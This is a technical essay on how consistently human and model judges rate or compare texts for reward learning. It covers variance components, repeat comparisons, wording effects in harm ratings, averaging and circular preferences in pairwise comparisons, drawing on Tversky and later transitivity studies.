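Judges can order the same items differently for several reasons, and each needs its own remedy. If judges answer carelessly, a designer can collect more answers. If some judges rate everything higher than others, a statistical correction can put their ratings on one scale. But if two judges see different things in the same text, neither remedy will make them agree, and the designer has to find out whether they are judging the same attribute.

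### Three sources of disagreement

Suppose several judges rate the harmfulness of a set of texts, and each judge rates every text more than once. A simple model of the rating that judge $j$ gives text $i$ on occasion $t$ is

$$X_{ijt} = \mu + \theta_i + s_j + d_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, and $\theta_i$ is how much more or less harmful than average the judges as a group find the text. The judge's severity is $s_j$, and in this formula a positive value means the judge rates everything higher. The judge-by-item difference, $d_{ij}$, is the part of this judge's reaction to this text that recurs every time and that other judges don't share. Someone who finds jokes about illness especially cruel has a positive $d_{ij}$ for those jokes. Occasion noise, $e_{ijt}$, is whatever changes when the same judge rates the same text again.

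Each term has a variance, known as a variance component. Suppose the components are 4 for the texts, 2 for severity, 3 for judge-by-item differences and 3 for occasion noise. One judge's ratings on two occasions then correlate at

$$\frac{4 + 3}{4 + 3 + 3} = 0.7$$

because the judge brings the same personal view both times. Two different judges share only the first component, so their ratings correlate at 4/10 = 0.4. Severity appears in neither figure, since adding a constant to all of a judge's ratings changes neither a correlation nor an order.

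Two judges' scores can therefore correlate highly even when one judge is much more severe than the other. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared scores for school essays. The average scores of two trained human raters differed by only 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while the averages of several language models differed by 15% to 33%. The models' correlations with human scores did not reveal this difference.

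If each judge rates each text only once, researchers can't tell whether an unexpectedly high rating reflects the judge's lasting opinion of that text (a judge-by-item difference) or a moment's inattention (occasion noise). Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, separated the two by having nearly a thousand people rate every voice or face twice. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) instead adds a judge-by-item term to the many-facet Rasch model.

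### Repeating a comparison

Judges contradict themselves more often than their accuracy suggests. If a judge picks A over B with probability $p$ on each occasion, and has forgotten the earlier answer, the chance of giving the same answer twice is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

because the judge can pick A both times or B both times. A judge who picks A 75% of the time repeats the answer with probability 0.5625 + 0.0625, or 62.5%. At 90%, the judge repeats it 82% of the time. Someone who answers at random still repeats half of their answers.

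*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two chatbot answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one of the answers drew on stored personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had originally called their preferred answer "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

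If $p$ were the same for every pair, a repeat rate of 68% would mean that people chose their usual favourite 80% of the time. The rates for "much" and "slightly" would correspond to 85% and 71%. However, participants could answer "about the same", so some of the changes were not reversals. The gap of 15 percentage points between the "much" and "slightly" repeat rates has a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be due to chance, although it makes sense that strong preferences would be more stable. Participants were also giving overall preferences, so some may have changed their answers only because they weighed the attributes differently the second time.

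The researchers responded by keeping only the "much better" judgments, 291 of 821. That gives a cleaner test of a reward model, but it removes the close pairs, which show how to order similar items.

A repeat rate can't be converted into a single accuracy figure when some pairs are harder than others. Suppose a judge always picks A in half of the pairs and guesses in the rest. This judge picks A 75% of the time on average and repeats 75% of the answers, whereas a judge with a 75% chance of picking A in every pair would repeat only 62.5%. A high repeat rate may just mean that the test contained many easy pairs. It may also come from a bias, since a judge who always picks the longer text will repeat every answer.

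A judge can change their answer without making a mistake. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) models a judge as having a stable set of answers they would accept for an item. If the set contains two answers and the form allows only one, the judge may pick a different one each time. Letting judges mark every answer they consider reasonable would distinguish these changes from careless ones.

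Repeats add fairly little work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each judge's items, with at least 20 other items in between, until each judge has 15 to 20 repeats. That is enough to catch most judges who answer comparisons at random, but not enough to rank the good ones. With 20 repeats, a judge who would give the same answer 80% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from about 60% to 95%.

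### The same request in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for inconsistency in two existing data sets. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so the researchers looked for pairs of requests with similar meanings. They represented each request as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and kept pairs whose embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.70 out of a maximum of 1. This gave seven pairs of requests and 673 pairs of ratings.

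One researcher then decided which differences mattered. In three of the seven pairs, the two requests seemed to ask for the same thing in different words. In the other four, one request seemed more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic account of children tormenting a cat.

| Type of pair | Result | Share of rating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent (281) | Within 15 points | 70.8% |
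| | 16 to 30 points apart | 12.5% |
| | More than 30 points apart | 16.7% |
| Non-equivalent (392) | More harmful request rated over 15 points higher | 27.0% |
| | Within 15 points either way | 65.1% |
| | More harmful request rated over 15 points lower | 7.9% |

The categories for non-equivalent pairs come from the paper's appendix. The main text's definitions are different and leave some answers without a category.

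People probably keep the order of two requests better than the numbers, as 16.7% and 7.9% suggest, but the two figures use different standards. The 16.7% counts gaps of more than 30 points in either direction, while the 7.9% counts only gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction.

A fairer comparison uses 15 points for both. On equivalent pairs, 29.2% of the ratings were more than 15 points apart, so about 14.6% would be in each direction if the wording favoured neither request. On non-equivalent pairs, 7.9% were that far apart in the wrong direction and 27.0% in the right direction. A real difference in harm therefore seems to roughly halve clear reversals and nearly double clear gaps in the right direction. When judges put a clear gap between non-equivalent requests, they got the expected order 77% of the time.

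That supports using the order of ratings rather than their exact size, but it is not strong evidence that the order is reliable. In nearly two-thirds of the non-equivalent cases, the ratings were too close to show a clear order. Judges who saw both requests side by side might have found many of these easy to order. The expected order is also one researcher's opinion about four pairs, so people who disagree with it are not necessarily inconsistent.

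#### Wording effects that cancel and wording effects that don't

When judges change their ratings in different directions, the changes can cancel out in the average. One equivalent pair asked how to look for weaknesses in an app, once in the words of a "security researcher" and once in those of someone studying penetration testing. About 22% of judges rated the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3.

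The other pair concerned tampering with a nuclear reactor's safety systems. 24% of judges scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, and the average scores were 79.6 and 64.7. Averaging over a hundred judges would not remove this effect, because more of them moved one way than the other. The difference may not be an error, since one version mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output, which some judges may have found less sinister.

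Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the large gaps as a sign that people construct their judgments on the spot from whatever words stand out. Some people probably do, but without ratings of exactly the same request on two occasions, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from wording and how much from ordinary occasion noise.

#### How common are inconsistent ratings?

The paper's headline figure for PluriHarms is 35.7%, the share of rating pairs (240 of 673) that were at least 15 points apart. This overstates the problem because it includes the non-equivalent pairs. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the judge rated the more harmful request clearly higher, as the researchers expected.

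The other data set, PRISM, contains scores for how much people liked a chatbot's answers. When the same person scored nearly identical material (embedding similarity of at least 0.90), the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of pairs (136 of 683). In a robustness check with the same cut-off, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs differed by that much, and the paper doesn't explain why the two rates differ. The larger set may include different answers to similar prompts, which people have good reason to score differently.

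Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 44 involved exactly the same prompt, answer and chatbot. These are real repeats, and some of the changes are striking. One person scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers sorted the 44 cases by their likely cause:

- 25 (57%) were non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real opinion and gave a score because the form required one.
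- 14 (32%) were constructed preferences, where the score depended on which consideration came to mind.
- 4 (9%) were signs of confusion, such as a high score for an answer that only repeated the prompt.
- 1 (2%) was a real opinion that had not yet settled.

The researchers selected cases whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so these shares, including the 57%, describe inconsistent scores rather than PRISM scores in general. The sorting also depended on whether the researchers could imagine someone having a preference about the content, which makes it unsurprising that they classed all 18 cases with greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes.

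Asking about one attribute may avoid some of this. People find it hard to say how much they like "Hi there! How can I help you today?", but they can easily say whether it is shorter than another greeting. Judging harmfulness is somewhere in between, since some requests raise no question of harm and others raise several.

#### Are inconsistent judges more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated an inconsistency ratio for each judge in PluriHarms. They grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variance of a judge's ratings within a theme by the variance of the same judge's ratings within random groups. Judges with ratios above the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average. Removing these judges changed the majority verdict on whether the request was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

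If these judges really are less consistent, their errors push the average towards leniency. But a theme contains both mild and serious requests, so a judge who distinguishes carefully between them will give scores that vary widely within it. A judge who gives every privacy request a 90 will look more consistent. Filtering by this ratio could remove the judges who provide the most information about order, so a designer should check the ratio against repeated ratings of the same requests before excluding anyone.

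### Agreement on different attributes

In HelpSteer2, weighted kappa was much lower for coherence and complexity than for helpfulness, possibly because the answers varied less on those two attributes. The formula for kappa shows roughly how large this effect could be.

Weighted kappa compares how far apart two judges' ratings are with how far apart they would be if the ratings were unrelated. If $D$ is the average squared difference between the judges, and both have the same average and the same standard deviation $SD$, then

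$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D}{2\,SD^2}$$

The table shows the typical gap between two judges, $\sqrt{D}$, on the five-point scale, estimated from this formula and the spread of the finished scores.

| Attribute | Kappa, initial ratings | Kappa, finished data | SD of scores | Estimated typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 0.82 points |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 0.82 points |
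| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.72 points |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.75 points |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.69 points |

The gaps are about the same size for all five attributes. They are approximate because single ratings vary more than finished scores, which combine several judges' ratings. If each finished score averages three ratings, the estimates rise to between 0.86 and 0.95 points but stay close together. So the judges do not seem to have been much worse at rating coherence than the other attributes.

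This doesn't make the ratings more useful for ordering these particular answers, and a reward component trained on them would still learn from a weak signal. But the remedy would be to collect answers that vary more in coherence, and the question may not need rewriting.

The rise in kappa between the initial and the finished data could have more than one cause. Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines, for instance on whether coherence should take earlier parts of a conversation into account, which may have helped the judges agree. They also used up to five judges per answer, kept the three who agreed most, and removed judges who often disagreed with others, discarding about half of all annotations. Keeping the three closest ratings out of five would raise agreement even if every judge answered at random.

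#### Why concrete attributes may get more agreement

If the items vary enough, judges often agree more about concrete attributes, both with themselves and with each other. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, had ten students rate 200 photographs twice for each of six attributes. With unfamiliar faces, one student's two ratings of how masculine or feminine a face looked correlated at 0.87, and two students' ratings correlated at 0.79. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. Students were less consistent about dominance and also had more lasting disagreements about it. The researchers estimated that students shared 79% of the stable variation in ratings of masculinity or femininity and 45% in ratings of dominance.

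Lavan and Sutherland found a similar pattern for voices and faces. In their first experiment, shared opinion contributed more than personal opinion to ratings of gender, age and health, and about equally to ratings of trustworthiness and friendliness. But judgments of age were less shared in their second experiment, where the people being rated ranged from their twenties to their forties rather than to their sixties. As with coherence, agreement depended on the range of items as well as on the attribute.

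One explanation is that a concrete attribute gives judges a single visible feature to look at. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* makes this argument for masculinity and skin tone, which are less ambiguous than trustworthiness. A vaguer attribute combines several features, and each judge can weigh them differently. People also often learn the true age or distance after guessing it, so they have more chances to correct these judgments than judgments of trustworthiness.

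*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) applied a similar test to chatbot answers. Eight people rated how alike two answers were, from 1 to 5, in form (layout, structure and style) and in meaning. Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.606 for form and 0.329 for meaning. But when they saw some pairs again, they gave the same rating about as often for meaning (19 of 24 times) as for form (18 of 24).

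Occasion noise is therefore unlikely to explain why the judges agreed less on meaning. Severity doesn't explain it either, because the rank correlation between judges, which ignores severity, was also lower for meaning (0.445) than for form (0.688). That leaves judge-by-item differences, such as disagreement over whether two answers that give the same advice for different reasons mean the same thing. Some of the gap may again be due to a narrower range for meaning, since two judges were within one point of each other almost as often for meaning (81.5%) as for form (84.1%). The repeats came in the same session as the originals, so judges may have remembered some answers.

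Agreement varies just as widely in research that sorts texts by concept. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) revisited 14 such studies and found an average alpha of 0.61 in the seven with the most human agreement and 0.28 in the other seven. The studies also differed in their texts and answer options, so the concept alone may not account for the gap. Still, a designer can't assume that people will agree as much on one attribute as they did on another.

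### Judges who read the question differently

Suppose judges who read "helpful" as "informative" and judges who read it as "emotionally supportive" rate the same three chatbot answers.

| Answer | "Informative" group | "Supportive" group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many facts, cold tone | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Some facts, friendly tone | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Few facts, warm tone | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |

The question lacks measurement invariance, meaning it doesn't measure the same attribute in both groups. The middle answer has the highest average rating, although neither group rates it highest. Repeating the question would not expose the problem, because each group applies its own meaning consistently. Correcting for severity would change nothing either, since both groups have the same average rating.

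Ghafouri and colleagues point out that if people understand the question alike but disagree because their values differ, a designer might train a separate reward for each person. If they disagree because they understand the question differently, the designer should fix the question first. In this example, that could mean asking about informativeness and emotional support separately.

Several methods can detect the difference:

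- **Differential item functioning.** The researcher places all judges on one scale, allows for each group's general severity, and looks for items that one group still rates unexpectedly high. Here the analysis would flag the cold, factual answer and the warm one.
- **Factor analysis across groups.** Judges also rate narrower features, such as the amount of information and the warmth of the tone. The researcher then checks whether "helpful" goes with the same features, and equally strongly, in every group.
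- **Interviews.** Judges explain what they think the question means and how they reached their answers.

The statistical methods need enough answers from each group, and researchers have to choose the groups. If half of the younger judges and half of the older ones read "helpful" as "supportive", comparing the judges by age will not reveal the difference. Even when the methods flag an item, the two groups may share a definition of "helpful" and disagree only about whether the answer meets it, so researchers often need interviews to find out why the groups differ.

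A designer can make the test much stronger by including items on which the likely readings give opposite answers, such as the cup held high above the keyboard in the laptop example. Without such items, people who mean different things by "close" could agree perfectly on the data set.

### What averaging can fix

The usual response to unreliable judges is to average several of them. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much this helps. If one judge has reliability $r$, the average of $n$ judges has reliability

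$$R_n = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.4$ and five judges, the reliability of the average is 2/2.6, or 0.77. It takes 14 judges to reach 0.9. The formula follows from the variance components. In the earlier example, the texts have a variance of 4, and judge-by-item differences and occasion noise add 3 each. Averaging five judges leaves the 4 unchanged and divides the other 6 by five, so the reliability is 4/(4 + 1.2), again 0.77. This assumes that the same judges rate every text. If each text has its own five judges, differences in severity also count as noise, and the reliability falls to 0.71.

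Asking one judge five times is much less effective. It reduces the occasion noise from 3 to 0.6, but the judge's personal view of each text remains, so the reliability is only 4/(4 + 3 + 0.6), or 0.53. With unlimited repeats it would not exceed 0.57. Repeats help identify where disagreement comes from, but a designer who wants a more reliable shared order should spend most of the budget on more judges.

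#### High reliability with little agreement

Average ratings become more reliable as the number of judges grows, so a highly reliable average is weak evidence that individuals agree. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, a study of how beautiful people find various images, the average ratings from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.976, while the typical correlation between two individuals was about 0.40. A reward component trained on the averages could predict the group's ratings very well and still be wrong about many members' tastes.

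In an even clearer example, Kramer and colleagues asked raters six questions, including how much the person in a photograph looked like the rater's own mother or father. For unfamiliar faces, the average correlation between two raters' answers to this question was only 0.08. They note that when the correlation between individuals is just 0.10, the average of 80 raters' answers has a reliability of 0.90. A large enough group would therefore produce a very stable order of faces by "resemblance to a parent". That order might reflect which faces look most like typical parents of students at that university, but a student couldn't use it to find out who looks like their own mother.

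#### Errors that remain

Averaging removes errors only if they differ from judge to judge. If most judges make the same mistake, it becomes part of $\theta_i$, and the average moves closer to the mistaken value as the group grows. Suppose a very large group's order would correlate at 0.6 with the attribute the designer has in mind. The average of $n$ judges then correlates with that attribute at $0.6\sqrt{R_n}$. With the reliabilities above, that correlation is 0.38 for one judge and 0.53 for five, and it never exceeds 0.6.

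Formatting can create a shared error of this kind. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* tested three pairs of answers with little meaning in common, after giving both answers in each pair the same formatting features, such as headers and bullet points. Judges rated the overall similarity of these pairs at 2.42 on average, compared with 2.13 for ordinary pairs with little common meaning. When asked about meaning alone, they rated the edited pairs lower than the ordinary ones (2.08 compared with 2.62). Three pairs are a very small sample, but a designer who asks "How similar are these answers?", meaning only their content, could get a stable average that partly measures layout. Asking directly about meaning is likely to help more than adding judges.

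Averaging also can't make up for an unrepresentative group. If all the judges come from one country, adding more of them makes the average a more precise estimate of how people in that country see harm. Averaging doesn't settle differences in how people read the question either, as the two meanings of "helpful" show. And if judges' standards all shift in the same direction over a long series of judgments, the average will shift too.

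#### Using more than the average

Sometimes a designer can learn more from the same ratings by keeping track of who gave them. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, tested this with 39 people in Thailand who answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. The task was to predict the distribution of 19 people's answers from the answers of a few others.

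The simple method shifted the small group's distribution of answers towards the distribution for a typical question. The alternative was a neural network that learned from earlier questions how each person's answers related to those of the 19 others. The network matched the simple method with 44% fewer people on a five-point scale and 54% fewer on the 11-point scale, but with yes-or-no answers it still needed about 17 people instead of 18.

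This happens because the simple method discards information. It estimates how many people would answer 3 or lower by counting how many in the small group did, so it treats a 1 and a 3 alike. The network can use the exact answer. If someone who is usually much harsher than others gives a mildly negative rating, most other people will probably give a positive one. Knowing that a person is harsh helps less with a yes-or-no answer, because it doesn't show how negative they are.

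The reduction in ratings would be smaller in practice, because the network must be trained on data from the people whose answers it predicts. In an example from Kagrecha and colleagues with 10,000 questions on a five-point scale, the total number of ratings falls by 20%, from 200,000 to 160,000. The method also works better if the same people answer most of the questions, but many annotation projects spread the work over hundreds of judges who share few items.

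The study's questions asked how people felt, for example about discussing politics with relatives, so it doesn't show how large the gain would be for an attribute such as harmfulness. The method should work for such attributes too if judges differ in stable ways. But the network learns to predict other people's answers, including any errors they make because they misread the question or let the formatting sway them.

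## Cycles in comparisons on one attribute

Suppose a judge says that text A is more harmful than text B, B is more harmful than C, and C is more harmful than A. These three answers form a circular triad. A reward component gives each text a single number, so it can't reproduce all three, because A's number would have to be both higher and lower than C's.

Only pairwise comparisons can reveal a circular triad. Ranking a set of texts or producing a feature trace puts the items in order, and rating texts one at a time gives numbers that already have an order. A designer who uses these formats will never see one, even if the judge's pairwise comparisons would have produced many.

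### Loops from noise alone

The three pairwise comparisons among three examples have eight possible patterns of answers, and two of them are circular, one in each direction. A judge who flips a coin for every answer therefore produces a circular triad 25% of the time.

Careful judges produce some too. Suppose A, B and C have latent values of 2, 1 and 0, and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. The judge chooses A over B 73.1% of the time, B over C 73.1% of the time and A over C 88.1% of the time. The chances of the two loops are

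$$P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A) = 0.731 \times 0.731 \times 0.119 = 0.064$$

$$P(B \succ A)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(A \succ C) = 0.269 \times 0.269 \times 0.881 = 0.064$$

The two possible cycles together make up about 12.7% of triads, even though the judge has a consistent underlying order. If the latent values are 6, 3 and 0, the rate falls to about 0.4%.

The two loops are equally likely for any latent values. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of choosing A over B are $e^{S_A - S_B}$. Multiplying the odds around the loop gives

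$$\frac{P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A)}{P(B \succ A)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(A \succ C)} = e^{(S_A - S_B) + (S_B - S_C) + (S_C - S_A)} = e^0 = 1$$

So if the answers are independent, a clear excess of loops in one direction is evidence against the model. Xing also proves the converse, that if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, some set of Bradley–Terry scores fits the probabilities exactly.

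An excess of one loop over its reverse doesn't show that the items lack an order, though. In Xing's example of uneven attention, X beats Y 60% of the time, Y beats Z 88% of the time and X beats Z 60% of the time, so the majority order is X, Y, Z. Yet the loop in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X has a probability of 21.1%, and its reverse has a probability of 2.9%.

Small imbalances between the two directions of cycle are even less informative. Thurstone's equal-noise model, with the same latent values of 2, 1 and 0, predicts that 4.5% of triads will form a cycle in one direction and 5.3% in the other. Position bias can produce a large imbalance even when the items are identical. If a judge picks the first item 70% of the time, and the designer always shows A before B, B before C and C before A, one cycle will occur 34.3% of the time and the other 2.7%. Randomising the order of presentation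 removes this imbalance.

### Stochastic transitivity

Because single answers are noisy, psychologists often state transitivity as a condition on choice probabilities. Suppose a judge chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time. Three common conditions specify how often the judge should then choose A over C. The last column assumes the first two rates are 70% and 80%.

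| Condition | How often the judge chooses A over C | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least half of the time | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least as often as the smaller of the other two rates | At least 70% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least as often as the larger of the other two rates | At least 80% |

The Bradley–Terry model satisfies weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity, and it also predicts an exact rate, which is 90.3% here. Xing's example satisfies the weak and moderate conditions but not the strong one. If a judge satisfies the weak condition, some order agrees with the majority on every pair, so a component could learn the right order from that judge.

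Even the weak condition is hard to test when items are nearly equal. Suppose three items are exactly equal and a judge compares each pair 21 times. Each majority is then equally likely to favor either item, so the three majorities form a loop 25% of the time. Comparing each pair 201 times would not change that rate.

### The coefficient of consistence

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith, in *On the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1940), proposed a single figure for how far a judge's answers fit one order. Researchers still cite their paper in work on language models, such as *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026). If a judge compares every pair of $n$ items once, without ties, and $d$ of the triads are circular, the coefficient of consistence for odd $n$ is

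$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{24d}{n^3 - n}$$

For even $n$, the denominator is $n^3 - 4n$. The fraction is the number of circular triads divided by the maximum possible, so ζ is 1 when there are none and 0 when there are as many as possible.

The circular triads are easy to count from the number of times each item wins. A triad without a loop always has exactly one item that beats both of the others. If item $i$ wins $w_i$ times, then

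$$d = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{w_i}{2}$$

A judge compares five texts, P, Q, R, S and T, in pairs. The answers fit that order, from most to least harmful, except that the judge calls T more harmful than Q. The texts win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, so $d$ = 10 − (6 + 1 + 1) = 2. The maximum $d$ for five texts is 5, so ζ is 0.6.

One odd answer has created two loops. If it had been about P and T, it would have created three, and ζ would be 0.4. If it had been about neighbours such as Q and R, it would have created none, because the answers would fit the order P, R, Q, S, T. The coefficient therefore misses mistakes between close items, which are the most common kind.

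A judge who answers at random also scores above zero on average. For odd $n$, the average coefficient is 3/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for five items and 0.14 for 21. With five items, random answers produce a perfect 1 about 12% of the time. With seven items this happens only about once in 400 attempts, so a designer who wants to use ζ to catch careless judges should include at least seven.

### Loops in pitch

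People's comparisons on a single perceptual attribute can be consistent and still form a cycle. *The Paradox of Pitch Circularity* (Deutsch, 2010) describes an experiment in which Roger Shepard played pairs of tones and asked whether each pair went up or down. The tones had a clear note name but no clear octave. Each combined components an octave apart, with a fixed pattern of loudness.

When two tones were close together on the circle of notes, listeners heard the pitch move along the shorter path between them. A listener can therefore hear every semitone step from C up to the next C as a rise, even though the last tone is the same as the first. Deutsch found similar loops with tones that each had a full series of harmonics. Listeners almost always followed the shorter path when the tones were a semitone apart, but did so less consistently as the distance grew.

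These loops don't come from careless answers, so asking again won't remove them. But the researchers designed the tones to be ambiguous, and most sounds have a clear enough octave to prevent the effect. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, also mentions some evidence of predictable loops when people judge which of two quantities is more numerous. Neither finding is much help in estimating how often answers about harmfulness or beauty would form loops.

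### Loops from hidden cues

A judge may have to compare several things to answer a question about one attribute. Suppose the judge uses three cues to decide which text is more harmful, and each text scores from 1 to 3 on each cue.

| Text | Danger | Cruelty | Number of people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If the judge chooses the text that is worse on most cues, B beats A on danger and cruelty, C beats B on danger and the number of people affected, and A beats C on cruelty and the number of people affected. These answers form a loop, so they don't put the texts in any order. The judge still has perfect test–retest agreement, because they will give the same answers next week, and so will anyone else who uses the rule.

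The rule discards the size of each difference. Raising A's last score from 3 to 9 would change none of the answers, but a judge who added up the scores would rate the three texts equal before the change and put A well ahead after it.

Tversky worked out when comparing cues one by one can create loops. In his additive difference model, a person compares items $x$ and $y$ on each cue, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds up the results. The person chooses $x$ if

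$$\sum_i \phi_i\left[u_i(x) - u_i(y)\right] > 0$$

Here $u_i$ is the subjective value on cue $i$, and $\phi_i$ converts a difference in that value into an advantage. Each $\phi_i$ increases with the difference and changes sign when the difference is reversed.

With one cue, loops are impossible, because the sign of the difference determines the choice and the values have an order. With two cues, the model rules out loops only if both functions have the same shape, apart from a change of unit. With three or more, every function must be a straight line to rule out loops, which means the judge is in effect adding up weighted scores. The majority rule is far from a straight line, because it counts a tiny difference as much as a huge one.

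A repeatable cycle in comparisons on a supposedly single attribute is therefore a reason to look for hidden cues. The designer can then train a separate component on each cue they find.

### Tversky's experiment with gambles

Loops can also arise when people ignore small differences. Tversky imagines an employer who picks the more intelligent of two applicants unless their scores are close, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. Suppose differences of up to 1 point in intelligence count as close, and three applicants have intelligence and experience scores of (2, 6), (3, 4) and (4, 2). The first beats the second on experience, and the second beats the third the same way. But the third beats the first on intelligence, because their intelligence scores differ by 2 points.

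To test whether people choose this way, Tversky used five gambles. The chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. The cards showed prizes as numbers but chances as black sectors of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were adjacent in this series and the better chance when they were far apart.

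Tversky tested 18 students and invited back the eight who showed signs of this pattern. They compared every pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their answers. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violation was significant for five by his own test. The first participant chose the higher-prize gamble 75%, 85%, 80% and 85% of the time in the four neighbouring pairs, but only 15% of the time when choosing between the two extreme gambles.

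The participants didn't notice the loops in their choices. One described using almost exactly the rule that Tversky had in mind, but didn't think it would lead to loops. Most said that people's preferences are and should be transitive. So when judges are confident that their order is consistent, that is only weak evidence that it is.

The spacing of the items also mattered. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met Tversky's criterion for circular choices with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning. Because he selected the gambles and the eight participants to produce loops, his results show that loops can happen but not how common they are.

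### Is each choice transitive?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that violations of weak stochastic transitivity don't show that anyone has a circular preference. Their example uses a single attribute, distance. A university teacher always meets a student at whichever of two places is closer, but teaches in a different building on each of three days. From closest to farthest, the places are ordered ABC from the first building, BCA from the second and CAB from the third. Over many meetings, the teacher chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, even though every choice follows that day's transitive order.

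The same could happen with closeness to a laptop if the judge sometimes thinks of the keyboard and sometimes of the screen or the charger.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a mixture model, in which a person may use a different order for each answer but every order is transitive. This model implies the triangle inequality:

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \leq 1$$

The teacher passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70% fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1. But this person satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, so the two tests can disagree in either direction.

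Six of Tversky's eight participants gave answers that violated the mixture model, but only one did so to a statistically significant degree. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students, without selecting those likely to produce loops. In each of three sets of gambles, each student compared every pair 20 times. Two of the 54 resulting sets of answers violated the model significantly, and both came from the same student. In simulations, the test detected about 77% of randomly chosen violations, so it isn't weak in general, although it could still be weak at detecting a particular kind of loop.

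They also show why a count of circular triads can mislead. In a set of 102 items, a single reversed answer can create one circular triad or 100, depending on which pair is reversed. In their experiment, the student with the significant violations had 29 and 46 circular triads out of 200 in the two sets. Another student had 55, about as many as coin-flipping would produce, but that student's answers still fitted the mixture model.

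#### Why a reward component needs more

The mixture model is a reasonable test of whether people are rational, but it's too lenient for reward learning. A judge who flips coins passes it, because an equal mixture of all possible orders also gives 50% for every pair. A reward component requires one order that holds across occasions. The teacher's choices violate that requirement as badly as a truly circular preference would, and no single score per place can match the majority on all three pairs.

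The remedy still depends on the cause. If the judge's reference point moves, the designer can specify which part of the laptop to measure from. If the judge follows a majority of cues, the designer has to separate the cues.

#### Later replies

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objects to the assumption that people draw a new order at random for every choice. Birnbaum instead proposes that people have true preferences, which may change between blocks of trials, and make random errors when answering. This matters because choice rates alone can hide loops. Suppose someone's true preferences form a loop in one direction in half of the blocks and in the other direction in the rest. Each option in a pair is then chosen 50% of the time, and the triangle inequality holds, although the preferences are never transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a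 mixture of intransitive preferences might also explain their data.

Asking every question twice within a block helps separate errors from true loops. A judge with Bradley–Terry values of 2, 1 and 0 would produce the same loop both times in only 0.8% of blocks, so noise is a poor explanation for a loop that keeps recurring.

Other researchers still find loops. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and fitted a simplified additive difference model to each person's choices. The model fitted most people very well, and many violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way it predicted. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a paradox in which each of three lotteries is more likely than not to beat the next. For example, one lottery might pay 2, 4 or 9, a second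 1, 6 or 8, and a third 3, 5 or 7, with equal chances. The first then beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. In Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, a loop was sometimes the most common pattern of preference, even after they considered transitive explanations.

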